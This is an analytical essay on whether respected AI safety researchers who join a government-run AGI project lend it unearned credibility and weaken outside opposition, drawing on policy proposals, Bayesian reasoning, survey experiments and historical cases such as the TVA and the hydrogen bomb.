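# Whether safety researchers who join a state AGI project lend it legitimacy

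## The choice and the argument against joining

A state AGI project is a programme run or directed by a national government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Advisers to the US Congress recommended one in 2024, and several analysts have since described what one might look like. A government that starts one will want safety researchers, who study how to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Those researchers will have to decide whether to work for it, and some will think the project reckless.

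One argument for refusing, the legitimation argument, is more about reputation than the work itself. A researcher known for caution makes a project look careful by joining it, which gives it credibility it has not earned. Once inside, she can no longer campaign against it, so fewer people are left who might stop it. Defenders of joining usually answer with the replacement argument, that if she refuses, someone less cautious will take the job. Physicists, doctors and psychologists have had much the same quarrel over earlier state programmes.

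### Proposals for a state project

The recommendation came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on the security implications of economic relations with China. The Commission's model was the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes its call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and notes that by February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting policy. The Commission can only advise, and its recommendation does not itself fund or establish a programme.

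Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something similar a few months earlier. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power. He thought this could happen without nationalisation. The Pentagon might deal with the AI companies roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government. Either arrangement would count as a state AGI project so long as the government directs the work, whoever employs the researchers.

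His reasons were mostly about security and command. He argued that a start-up cannot keep a trained model out of the hands of Chinese intelligence. He expected AGI to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and thought no chief executive should have sole control of it. He also worried that companies racing each other would neglect safety. He was not confident that a government would do well, but he was confident that the alternative was worse. He mainly presented all this as a prediction that the project is coming, and left open whether it will be any good. Although no such project existed yet, he made a case for joining it, writing that for the researchers who get the call, "it will be our duty to serve the free world".

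Other writers have asked how to build such a project well. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US should centralise AGI development. She asks what would reduce the danger if it did, and draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Among her seven features are:

- a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models;
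- thresholds of risk beyond which development must halt, with both technical staff and leaders able to trigger an emergency pause;
- formal checkpoints at which the project must make a positive case for safety before it continues;
- a channel through which technical staff can dissent and have the dispute settled, with a stand-in to represent them so that they stay anonymous.

Almost every item on that list needs people who understand how advanced AI could go wrong. A better-designed project therefore needs more safety researchers, and is harder to carry out if they all refuse.

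In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) would rather copy the Apollo programme. They estimate that the two programmes cost about the same, roughly 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, or $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian-led. Much of their argument rests on trust. They argue that people adopt only the technology they trust, and that a secret, centralised AGI programme would feed public suspicion more than anything else could. They want heavy spending on safety research partly because preventing accidents keeps the public's trust. That is sensible, but it means that safety staff would have two jobs in such a project, making it safer and helping it keep public support. The legitimation argument concerns cases where they do more to keep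 public support than to make the project safer.

People also disagree about whether to centralise AGI development at all. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares a single project with several competing ones. A single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but it would also concentrate power, and nobody knows whether it would speed up or slow down the race with China. Forethought guesses that centralising would do net harm, but stresses its uncertainty. It also rejects the idea that centralisation is inevitable.

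### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has announced no state AGI project. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, the Force is a task force on AI in general. Five days earlier Trump had signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that changed the official term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which federal agencies now have to use.

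The Force also doesn't build anything. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that it has no statutory authority and no budget. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it coordinates the federal effort on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, found the administration relying on voluntary reviews of new models and on companies policing themselves. She also reported that the group would work for 120 days before making recommendations, or until about the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement. Two weeks in, the Force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. This is far short of a trillion-dollar cluster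 in the desert, but Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed, and the Force could still recommend something larger.

The nearest thing to a national AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since late 2025. Its founders also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the department describes it in *The Genesis Mission* (2025) as a scientific platform. Its purpose is to speed up research with AI rather than to build AGI.

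Pressure for more state control comes from several directions. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 per cent stake in AI companies, a plan Kimball attacked in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in October and called for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). The R Street Institute opposes state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government stake would create a state AGI project only if officials used it to direct the companies towards AGI, and Sanders seems to want the opposite. On 2 December, Bolt reported in *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) that Sanders was about to demand a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

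### Two senses of legitimacy

The argument against joining depends on distinguishing two senses of "legitimacy". A project has descriptive legitimacy if people accept it as rightful or trustworthy, and normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance.

A man in a yellow vest might charge drivers five pounds each to park in a field next to a village fair. If they all pay because they believe he is entitled to charge them, he has descriptive legitimacy. Whether he has normative legitimacy depends on whether the farmer who owns the field hired him, which none of the drivers will check. If the farmer didn't hire him, he has the drivers' acceptance without deserving it. Drivers might argue with the farmer's daughter, who has no vest, even though she has every right to the money.

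The worry is that respected recruits work like the vest, but a researcher, unlike a vest, can inspect the project. A good safety researcher might find a serious flaw and get it fixed, and the project would then deserve some of the extra trust that her name brings. Higher descriptive legitimacy becomes harmful only when public acceptance exceeds what the safeguards justify.

A state AGI project can be far too dangerous even if an elected legislature lawfully authorises, funds and oversees it. To deserve acceptance, the project needs both legal authority and safety, and a safety researcher who joins vouches mainly for its safety.

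### The argument in five premises

The full legitimation argument follows. In it, "outside opposition" means critics, voters, legislators and campaigners who are not part of the project but could stop it, slow it or put conditions on it.

1. The state AGI project, as the government plans it, is too dangerous.
2. Outside opposition could stop the project or make it safer.
3. When respected safety researchers join, they raise the project's credibility beyond what it has earned.
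4. Their joining also weakens the outside opposition.
5. The harm from this extra credibility and weaker opposition outweighs the good that the researchers could do inside.

Therefore, respected safety researchers should not join.

Either of premises 3 and 4 could hold without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Even if nobody outside the project changes their mind on hearing that a famous researcher has joined, the opposition has lost someone who could have testified against the project in a hearing. If the recruit had never spoken in public, the opposition loses very little, but a minister can still point to her when someone asks whether the project is safe.

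The argument depends on premise 2 more than it first appears to. If critics had no chance of changing the project, weakening them would do little harm, and the public's opinion of the project would hardly matter. The word "respected" limits the argument to researchers whose reputations matter to outsiders. A graduate student whom no legislator has heard of can mostly ignore it. The argument also faces a difficulty, because the researchers whose names would lend the project the most credibility are often the ones who could do the most good inside it, so the two sides of premise 5 tend to grow together.

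The replies apply to different premises. Someone who thinks a strong board and real powers to pause would make the project safe enough rejects premise 1. So does someone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks private companies would be even more dangerous, since "too dangerous" has to mean too dangerous compared with some alternative. His claim that the project is inevitable counts against premise 2, at least if "inevitable" means that critics can neither stop it nor change its terms. One can dispute premise 3 by doubting that outsiders notice who works on a project, or that they trust a critic once she is on its payroll. One can dispute premise 4 by arguing that the opposition's strength lies with voters and legislators, or that a well-placed insider helps it more than another outside critic would. The replacement argument counts against premise 5, because the good a researcher does inside includes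 keeping a less cautious person out of her job.

One response disputes none of the five premises. Philosophers who write about dirty hands hold that a person can do what is best overall and still do something wrong, so a researcher might be right to join and yet be accountable for doing something wrong.

### Why a state is not just a larger company

Safety researchers already face a version of this choice with private AI companies. The choice is different with a government because of secrecy law, public authority, and funding that legislators must approve.

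A researcher who regrets joining a company can resign and give interviews, within the limits of her contract, but on a classified project she could be prosecuted for describing what alarmed her. Aschenbrenner expects the core team to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Outsiders would then see a trusted researcher join and hear nothing afterwards, and they might well take her silence for approval. Hastings-Woodhouse wants stronger whistleblower protection for this reason, including for staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help, but even an effective internal channel for dissent does not by itself inform voters. Very deep secrecy weakens premise 3, because the public cannot be reassured by who works on a project it does not know exists, and a famous recruit would reassure only the officials with clearance.

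Public authority matters because a government can shut out rival projects. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might allow the executive to corner the supply of computing power and so in effect ban large training runs elsewhere, although lawyers dispute how far those powers reach. Forethought points out that if there were only one project, fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Each remaining independent expert would then matter more, and so would the loss of each one who joined the project, which strengthens premise 4. But a government also comes with courts, elections and a constitution, and Aschenbrenner is right that these have held up far longer than any company's governance. Those checks give a state project some claim to normative legitimacy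 that a private laboratory lacks. The strength of that claim depends on whether the checks still work on a project with no rivals and few informed critics.

A government programme also depends on legislators for money, whereas a company can raise capital from investors who have never thought about safety. For example, Congress was still settling the Genesis Mission's 2027 funding when Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told her, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress." Officials who need legislators' support have good reason to want respected scientists beside them, and opponents know that legislators are the people to persuade. The dependence on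 legislators therefore supports premise 2 and makes the credibility in premise 3 worth having.

This is only modest support. Nothing in Wilkinson's account suggests that Congress refused the money because of safety worries, and the mission had other resources. About fifteen federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. A determined government can also hide a project from its legislators. Most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project while they were funding it. Aschenbrenner, who wants a successor to that project, thinks this secrecy should not be repeated and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

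## How a respected recruit changes what others believe about a project

According to Premise 3 of the legitimation argument, respected safety researchers who join a project raise its credibility beyond what it has earned. That can happen only if outsiders notice who has joined and conclude too much from it. We can work out how much they should conclude using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

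### Joining as a signal

Suppose a legislator thinks a state AGI project has a 50 per cent chance of being adequately safe. Statisticians call this starting estimate his prior. A well-known safety researcher has seen the project's plans, but the legislator has not. He believes there is a 60 per cent chance she would join if the project were safe and a 20 per cent chance if it were unsafe. She might turn down even a safe project because she likes her present job. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

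Now she joins. Out of 100 such projects, 50 safe and 50 unsafe, she would join 30 of the safe ones and 10 of the unsafe ones. Of the 40 projects she joins, then, 30 are safe, and the legislator should raise his estimate to 75 per cent. This revised estimate is his posterior. In symbols, with the upright bar meaning "given that":

P(safe | joins) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

If she refuses, his estimate should fall to 20 in 60, or 33 per cent, because she would refuse 20 of the safe projects and 40 of the unsafe ones.

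The strength of the signal depends on the ratio between her two probabilities of joining, called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. If it were 1, she would be equally likely to join either sort of project and he would learn nothing. With the same ratio, some people should change their estimates more than others. A campaigner who starts at 10 per cent should go up to 25, and an enthusiast who starts at 90 should go up to 96. The undecided legislator moves furthest, and people like him decide close votes on funding.

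Her refusal lowers his estimate only if he hears about it. Governments announce who accepts, but most refusals stay private. Suppose officials approach five researchers, each of whom decides independently with the probabilities above, and only one accepts. A legislator who knew this should lower his estimate to about 16 per cent, because a single acceptance in five is far more likely when the project is unsafe. If he hears only about the acceptance and assumes officials asked nobody else, he raises it to 75 per cent. Researchers can correct this by refusing in public, as thousands of scientists did in the 1980s when they pledged to take no money from the Star Wars missile-defence programme.

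### When observers misread the motive

A diner who sees the town's health inspector walk into a restaurant might take it as a good sign, but can't tell from the street why the inspector is there. The visit is a good sign if he has come for lunch, means much less if he has come to inspect the kitchen, and is a bad sign if he has come because somebody fell ill.

Safety researchers join projects for different reasons. Some would work only on a project they thought basically sound. Others would join a project they thought unsound in order to limit the harm, which the replacement argument supports. Suppose a researcher of the second kind would join a safe project with probability 0.6 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. Out of 50 safe and 50 unsafe projects, she would join 30 safe ones and 25 unsafe ones, so her joining should raise the legislator's estimate that a project is safe only to 30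 in 55, or about 55 per cent.

| How the researcher chooses | Joins a safe project | Joins an unsafe project | Estimate if she joins | Estimate if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly joins projects she trusts | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 33% |
| Also joins unsafe projects, to limit harm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% | 44% |

Suppose the researcher joins to limit harm, but the legislator believes she joins only projects she trusts. His confidence in the project rises to 75 per cent when the evidence supports 55, giving the project 20 percentage points of credibility it has not earned. Joining therefore lends a project the most legitimacy when observers misread the recruit's motive.

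If an observer understands how a researcher decides which projects to join, her choices can't inflate his trust on average, though he may be wrong about a particular project. If she joins only projects she mostly trusts, she joins 40 in 100 and refuses 60. His trust is 75 per cent for the 40 and 33 per cent for the 60, which averages to the 50 per cent he started with. If she also joins some projects to limit harm and he doesn't know it, she joins 55 and refuses 45. His estimates for each group stay the same, so their average rises to about 56 per cent although no project has become safer.

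The recruit might justify the extra credibility by making projects safer after she joins. For an estimate of 75 per cent to be right, she would have to fix 45 per cent of the unsafe projects she joins. If she fixed one in ten, which would be a remarkable achievement, the right estimate would be 59 per cent, and most of the extra credibility would still be unjustified.

The more safety researchers accept the replacement argument, the more of them will join projects they think unsafe, and the less their joining should reassure anyone. Outsiders will probably be slow to notice this change.

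The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about the risk of AI takeover, raised this worry about himself when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic in 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* includes the objection that safety-minded people who join AI companies "will signal an inaccurate degree of endorsement" of those companies' behaviour, and so lead others to trust them too much. Carlsmith admitted that his choice sent some signal, since he would have been less comfortable joining some of Anthropic's competitors.

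The rest of his reasoning suggests that the signal should be weak. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but this did not settle the matter for him, because he knew people who were right to work at institutions he thought much more likely to be harmful. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thought that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any of the companies now trying to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, go ahead with what is currently known. People who heard only that someone prominent for worrying about AI had joined the company would guess very little of this.

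Carlsmith published all this partly so that people would not have to guess. But the essay is long, with 25 footnotes, and readers who finished it disagreed about what it showed. One commenter thought it read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and another felt good about the move because Carlsmith seemed so thoughtful. He had agreed with the company beforehand that he could write freely about most things other than his own work there. A researcher on a classified project might not be able to publish such an essay.

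### Who is watching

Legislators are the audience best placed to find out why a researcher joined, because they can call her to a hearing or a closed briefing and ask. But they vote on many things they cannot assess, and a respected name gives them a reason for voting yes that they can repeat to their constituents. A legislator who already wants the project, perhaps because the data centre would be in his district, has little reason to ask what she thinks of it.

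Most of the public has never heard of any AI safety researcher. News of a recruit will probably reach them as "leading experts have joined", without her name or her reasons. Many won't notice it, and those who do are likely to misread her motive as a result.

Other possible recruits know her papers and often know her, so they are less likely to mistake an attempt to limit harm for approval of the project. They may still follow her, because her presence shows them that they would have good colleagues and wouldn't lose all their friends by joining. That can mislead outsiders, who look at how many researchers have joined. If three researchers join independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the ratios multiply to 27, and an observer who starts at 50 per cent should go up to 96 per cent. If two of the three joined only because the first one did, he has learned little more than he would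 from one. It is hard to tell from outside whether they joined independently.

Foreign governments may care less about a project's safety than about its strength. A rival state that learns of several famous recruits could be relieved that the project is less likely to lose control of its AI, or it could decide that the project is serious and speed up its own project. There is very little evidence on which reaction to expect, and a rival with a competent intelligence service will have better sources than public announcements.

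### What experiments find about expert opinion

Apparently nobody has tested whether a famous safety researcher's name makes people trust an AGI project more. The closest experiments look at how people respond when they learn what experts or better-informed citizens think.

People sometimes change their opinions without hearing a new argument. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports five studies on consensus conferences, meetings where citizens weigh expert evidence on a policy. Participants learned how a conference had changed the opinions of a sample of citizens, but they received no new information about the merits of the policies. Their opinions shifted on several of the policies, though not all. The case of a recruit is quite similar, since a name on a staff list contains no argument either.

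Hearing what experts think can also change what people think of the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) is a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Its central idea is that messages about the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change inform people about climate scientists as well as about the climate. The calculation above left this effect out because it held the researcher's reputation fixed. A voter who is already suspicious of the project might hear that she has joined and decide that she was never as careful as people thought, which would hurt her reputation without helping the project.

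Experts had much less influence in another experiment, in which participants made predictions about the economy after learning what a group of experts had predicted under the same incentives. Even when more than 90 per cent of the experts agreed, only 24 per cent of participants followed them on unemployment and 34 per cent on inflation. The experts had about as little influence when the topic was not political. If so few people follow a near-unanimous panel on unemployment, one scientist joining an AGI project is unlikely to change many minds about AGI.

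The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* describes 2013 work that points the same way. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the opinions of ordinary Americans with those of a panel of economists. The two groups tended to differ more on questions where the economists agreed most with each other. This is only a correlation, and economists may agree most on technical points that nobody has explained to the public. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public simply adopts an expert consensus.

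Whom the experts work for also matters. In a US survey experiment on government scientific advisory boards, respondents thought boards made up mostly of industry scientists were more likely to promote business interests than boards made up mostly of academics. Liberals were also less likely than conservatives to trust the industry-heavy boards to protect health and the environment. Another US survey found that a scientist's party affiliation and professional background both affected whether people wanted her as an adviser to local government. A researcher who leaves a university for a president's flagship project lends it her name by going to work for it, and some of the president's opponents will probably stop treating her as independent.

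Together, these findings make a large effect on the general public unlikely. Most of them concern groups of people with a stated opinion, whereas a recruit is one person who may have said nothing about the project. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán asked 1,200 people in Spain to evaluate imaginary European AI regulators whose management boards and ethics committees varied in membership and powers. A similar experiment could test the effect of a recruit directly, using imaginary AGI projects and varying whether a well-known safety researcher is on the staff and whether she has said why she joined. Testing legislators and their advisers would be better still, since a name could matter a good deal to a committee of twenty but make no difference to an opinion poll.

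### Safetywashing and cheaper kinds of reassurance

Safetywashing means using safety work or safety staff to make a project look safer than it is. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper about the tests that developers use to measure AI safety, describes how this can happen without anybody lying. One way is "safety by association", in which people label research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Another is public relations, in which a company presents gains in capability as progress on safety by reporting scores on safety tests that improve whenever a model becomes more capable. The paper recommends that developers claim to have improved safety only when the improvement is larger than greater capability alone would have produced.

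Officials on a state project might mistakenly count hiring a famous researcher as a safety measure in itself, and feature her team in the press without giving the team power to delay anything. Even if she were sincere and did excellent research for years, the project could remain far too dangerous, and the quality of her work would make the project easier to defend.

The charge of safetywashing is also easy to abuse. Safety work is harder to judge than a factory's emissions, which can be measured, because experts still disagree about which kinds of work matter. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely, and who works on biased medical software instead, is making AI safer in her view. Critics could accuse her employer of safetywashing when they really disagree with her about what the dangers are. A fairer test is whether officials claim more for the work than the people doing it would.

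Some people in AI safety doubt that their work does much to reassure people. Research on preventing an AI takeover is expensive, and it sounds strange to anyone who does not already worry about takeovers. Officials can get more goodwill for less money from a published list of principles or a polite chatbot. Outsiders also have trouble telling a first-rate safety team from a mediocre one. If all this is right, a researcher who refuses to join deprives the project of little legitimacy, because it could have got enough from those cheaper sources.

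I find no reason to doubt this about people who follow AI casually.

A list of principles or a polite chatbot is less convincing to people who know the field, such as machine-learning researchers deciding whether to join and the specialists who brief legislators. They can tell these from a serious attempt to keep a powerful system under control. When a senator asks in a hearing whether the project could get out of hand, naming a recruit who has spent fifteen years on that question sounds more like an answer than pointing to a polite chatbot does.

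### How governments have publicised their recruits

The UK government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in the summer of 2023 to assess the risks of the most advanced AI models. The taskforce's first progress report, published that September, opened with a list of its advisers and researchers (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, whom the report described as a winner of "the Nobel Prize of Computing", and Paul Christiano, "one of the leading researchers in the field of AI Alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The director of the intelligence agency GCHQ was also on the board. Yarin Gal of Oxford was to be research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge would help plan the research.

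The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, measured its progress partly by its recruits' experience. When he arrived in June, the department had one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. He then asked other researchers to apply and other organisations to get in touch, so he was clearly addressing possible recruits, among others. He also praised the "'General Groves' energy" of the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, referring to the general who ran the Manhattan Project.

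The Taskforce tested models that companies had built, so it was not a state AGI project. Hogarth wanted it to be a neutral third party so that companies would not be evaluating their own models. Bengio and Christiano lent their names to the sort of work they had been calling for, and much of the trust they brought was probably deserved. But a government that was building AGI could write the same report with the same biographies. An advisory seat usually takes much less of a researcher's time than a job, and in this case the advisers joined first.

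The Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), continued the habit. In 2024 it wrote that its staff worked with "some of the great minds in the field", and it named Gal, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield as research directors and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. It called its advisory board, which still included Bengio, exceptional.

The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced in July that Lord Vallance would chair a new AI Taskforce to spread AI through public services and the economy. Vallance was the British government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic and is not an AI safety researcher. The press release described him as "widely respected across all fields", and he said that the government was "sending a signal" about its commitment to the opportunities of AI. This is some support for the view that officials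 can do without safety researchers, at least when they want to advertise growth.

The British government was still interested in safety researchers after AISI changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security". In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quoted the prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that Britain was "better prepared" for AI thanks to Leung. The headline gave her two new titles, but the text below said that she was giving up two full-time posts for personal reasons and would continue to advise the government. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead, but readers who saw only the headline would have thought her involvement was growing. A researcher's name could stay as prominent as before even after she cuts back her work for a state project.

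By contrast, the American launch in October 2026 put no AI safety researchers in charge. Stan reported that Trump chose four government officials, Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the president had met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies before the announcement. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the small government division that tests new AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If the administration had wanted to borrow the reputations of safety researchers, it could have started by appointing one to that post.

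So a government may not recruit respected researchers, in which case premise 3 would not apply. But the Force is a poor guide to what a state AGI project would do, because it did not have to ask Congress for money. Officials who needed $100 billion a year from sceptical legislators would have a much stronger reason to recruit someone as respected as Bengio.

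## How joining can weaken opposition from outside

Premise 4 of the legitimation argument is that respected researchers weaken outside opposition when they join the project. The opposition loses any work they did for it, and secrecy rules and colleagues then discourage them from criticising the project in public. The remaining critics can look extreme without them, and nobody can tell how many people inside would support a halt.

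### Critics who leave

Few people can explain how an advanced AI might escape control and keep a senator's attention while doing so. Suppose the opposition has ten such people and the project hires four. If the ten were interchangeable, the loss is small, because the other six can still testify. The loss is much larger if one of the four was the only critic who could read the project's technical plans and spot what was missing.

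Governments sometimes bring critics inside on purpose. The sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. He defined it as absorbing people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence". An organisation may have to give real power to an outside group that is strong enough to hurt it, which Selznick called informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, which usually happens when an organisation needs to look legitimate, it gives people visible positions and some of the work but keeps the decisions for itself.

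The TVA did both. It handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, the lobby for better-off farmers. In return, the colleges and their allies defended the agency, but they also changed it. The TVA largely gave up on keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, and it sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. The local farmers' associations it encouraged mostly carried out programmes that others had designed. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, attributes more of that history to conflict and domination, so co-optation may account for less than Selznick thought.

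If Selznick was right, officials running a state AGI project will court critics when they feel threatened, for example before a close vote on funding, and will give them as little power as they can. A seat on an advisory board that cannot delay a training run would be formal co-optation. Researchers with a strong movement behind them might get more, perhaps a veto. But the Farm Bureau remained a separate organisation that could have opposed the TVA at any time, whereas a researcher who takes a job on her own has no such organisation behind her. The movement that made her worth hiring also gets weaker when she leaves it, so she should settle her terms before she signs.

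### Insiders who fall silent

The law would make it difficult for a researcher who joined a classified American project to keep criticising it. People who get access to classified information sign an agreement that binds them for life, and they can go to prison under the Espionage Act for disclosing defence secrets, even if the disclosure helps the public. Many also have to show the government anything they write about their work before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing this. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though it had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified.

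The government can also withdraw her security clearance, and judges rarely question its reasons. If every job on the project needs a clearance, she can no longer work there, even if she has leaked nothing.

The hydrogen bomb is a good example of how advising the government from inside can keep scientists' objections out of public debate. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build one. All eight members present agreed. Their report was secret, so when President Truman overruled them three months later, voters did not know that his scientific advisers had been unanimous. When the physicist Hans Bethe criticised the decision in *Scientific American* that spring, the Commission objected to parts of the article and had 3,000 printed copies destroyed. In 1954 it revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after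 a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges. Without clearances, the eight would have known less about the bomb but could have opposed it publicly.

American intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, and Congress could extend that right to staff on an AGI project. A few legislators would then know what was wrong, but they couldn't tell voters.

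Companies can silence people too, but they find it harder to keep doing so. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running account of the affair, reports that the company quickly retreated, saying it would no longer strip people of their shares for refusing to sign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it never had. A government that gave up such agreements under similar criticism could still use the Espionage Act to deter former staff from speaking.

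Researchers can feel pressure from colleagues to stay quiet even when the law lets them speak. One former OpenAI researcher recalled being afraid to say things that might get him fired, even though he hardly cared at the time whether he stayed. Most people are uncomfortable telling a reporter that a project is reckless when they work with the people who run it.

### Why unhappy insiders stay

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the best-known account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to speak up. Voice works best when managers know that the person complaining might leave.

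Exit can remove the people best placed to press for change. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry instead. The most demanding customers, who would have complained the loudest, switched first, and their departure hardly hurt the railway because it could count on public money. The opposition to a state AGI project could weaken in the same way if its most capable members took jobs inside. The project's safety team could also weaken if its best members resigned, and a project with guaranteed funding might tolerate resignations that would alarm a company's leaders.

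Leaving also achieves less when the organisation can harm everyone. A parent can move a child to a better school, but a researcher who leaves an AGI project still has to live in a world with AGI. Hirschman thought people in this position might stay far too long, because they believe things would be even worse without them. The worse the organisation gets, the more necessary they feel. He saw some use in this, since a powerful state on a dangerous course needs a few sensible people still in office when the crisis comes.

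In his chapter on the United States, Hirschman writes that Americans have given exit, or leaving, "an extraordinarily privileged position", yet rule it out altogether in a few key situations. His main example was the Johnson administration, where senior officials who doubted the Vietnam War almost never resigned in protest. He drew on James Thomson, a former official, who had described how the White House tamed its doubters by making each of them the official dissenter. The dissenter felt he had done his duty by speaking, and everyone else could discount what he said because they knew it in advance. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." A safety researcher whose colleagues always ask her for "the safety view" in the last five minutes of a meeting should worry that she has been given the same role.

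On this account, insiders will often stay silent, though the silence might not last. In a later essay, Hirschman admitted that he had treated speaking up as nearly always a burden. The 1970 protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people can also find it rewarding. Insiders who have kept quiet for years could start speaking up within a week of each other.

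### The critics who are left

Suppose a company wants to dig a quarry beside a village and invites the local solicitor and a retired engineer onto its advisory panel. Both accept, hoping to limit the dust. At the next public meeting, the main speaker against the quarry is a man who believes it is giving him headaches, although digging hasn't started. His neighbours may conclude that only unreasonable people oppose the quarry.

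An opposition can gain from having extreme members as long as it has moderate ones too. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew as more radical groups became prominent. One explanation is that donors who disliked the radicals wanted someone respectable to support instead. If the respectable critics of an AGI project all work for it, officials can refer worried legislators to them as the reasonable people to talk to, and the project benefits from their contrast with more radical critics outside.

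Joining weakens outside opposition less when respected researchers refuse to join. While Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, keeps warning about AI from outside, the opposition is hard to dismiss as a fringe. A state project would have to recruit many people to leave the opposition with no respectable members. The danger is greater on narrow technical questions, where there may be only two or three credible critics.

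### Counting the people who want a halt

In February, Tech Brew (2026) quoted a *New Yorker* profile in which a researcher at Anthropic admitted that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop". A legislator who reads this can't tell how many of his colleagues agree with him, and the colleagues may not know either.

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, writing about AI companies in 2025, argued that this ignorance is one of the main obstacles to stopping. Many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction work at these companies in the hope of making them safer, but would still prefer a ban on AGI to the present race. Bagiński and Buteau think these employees should say so publicly, in words that outsiders can understand. They can keep their jobs, and needn't call the race insane if doing so would hurt them too much. Bagiński and Buteau also want employees with influence to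 press their employer to promise not to punish anyone for speaking, and to tell the public if it refuses. They want everyone else to praise people who join and speak out, and to be very sceptical of people who join and say nothing.

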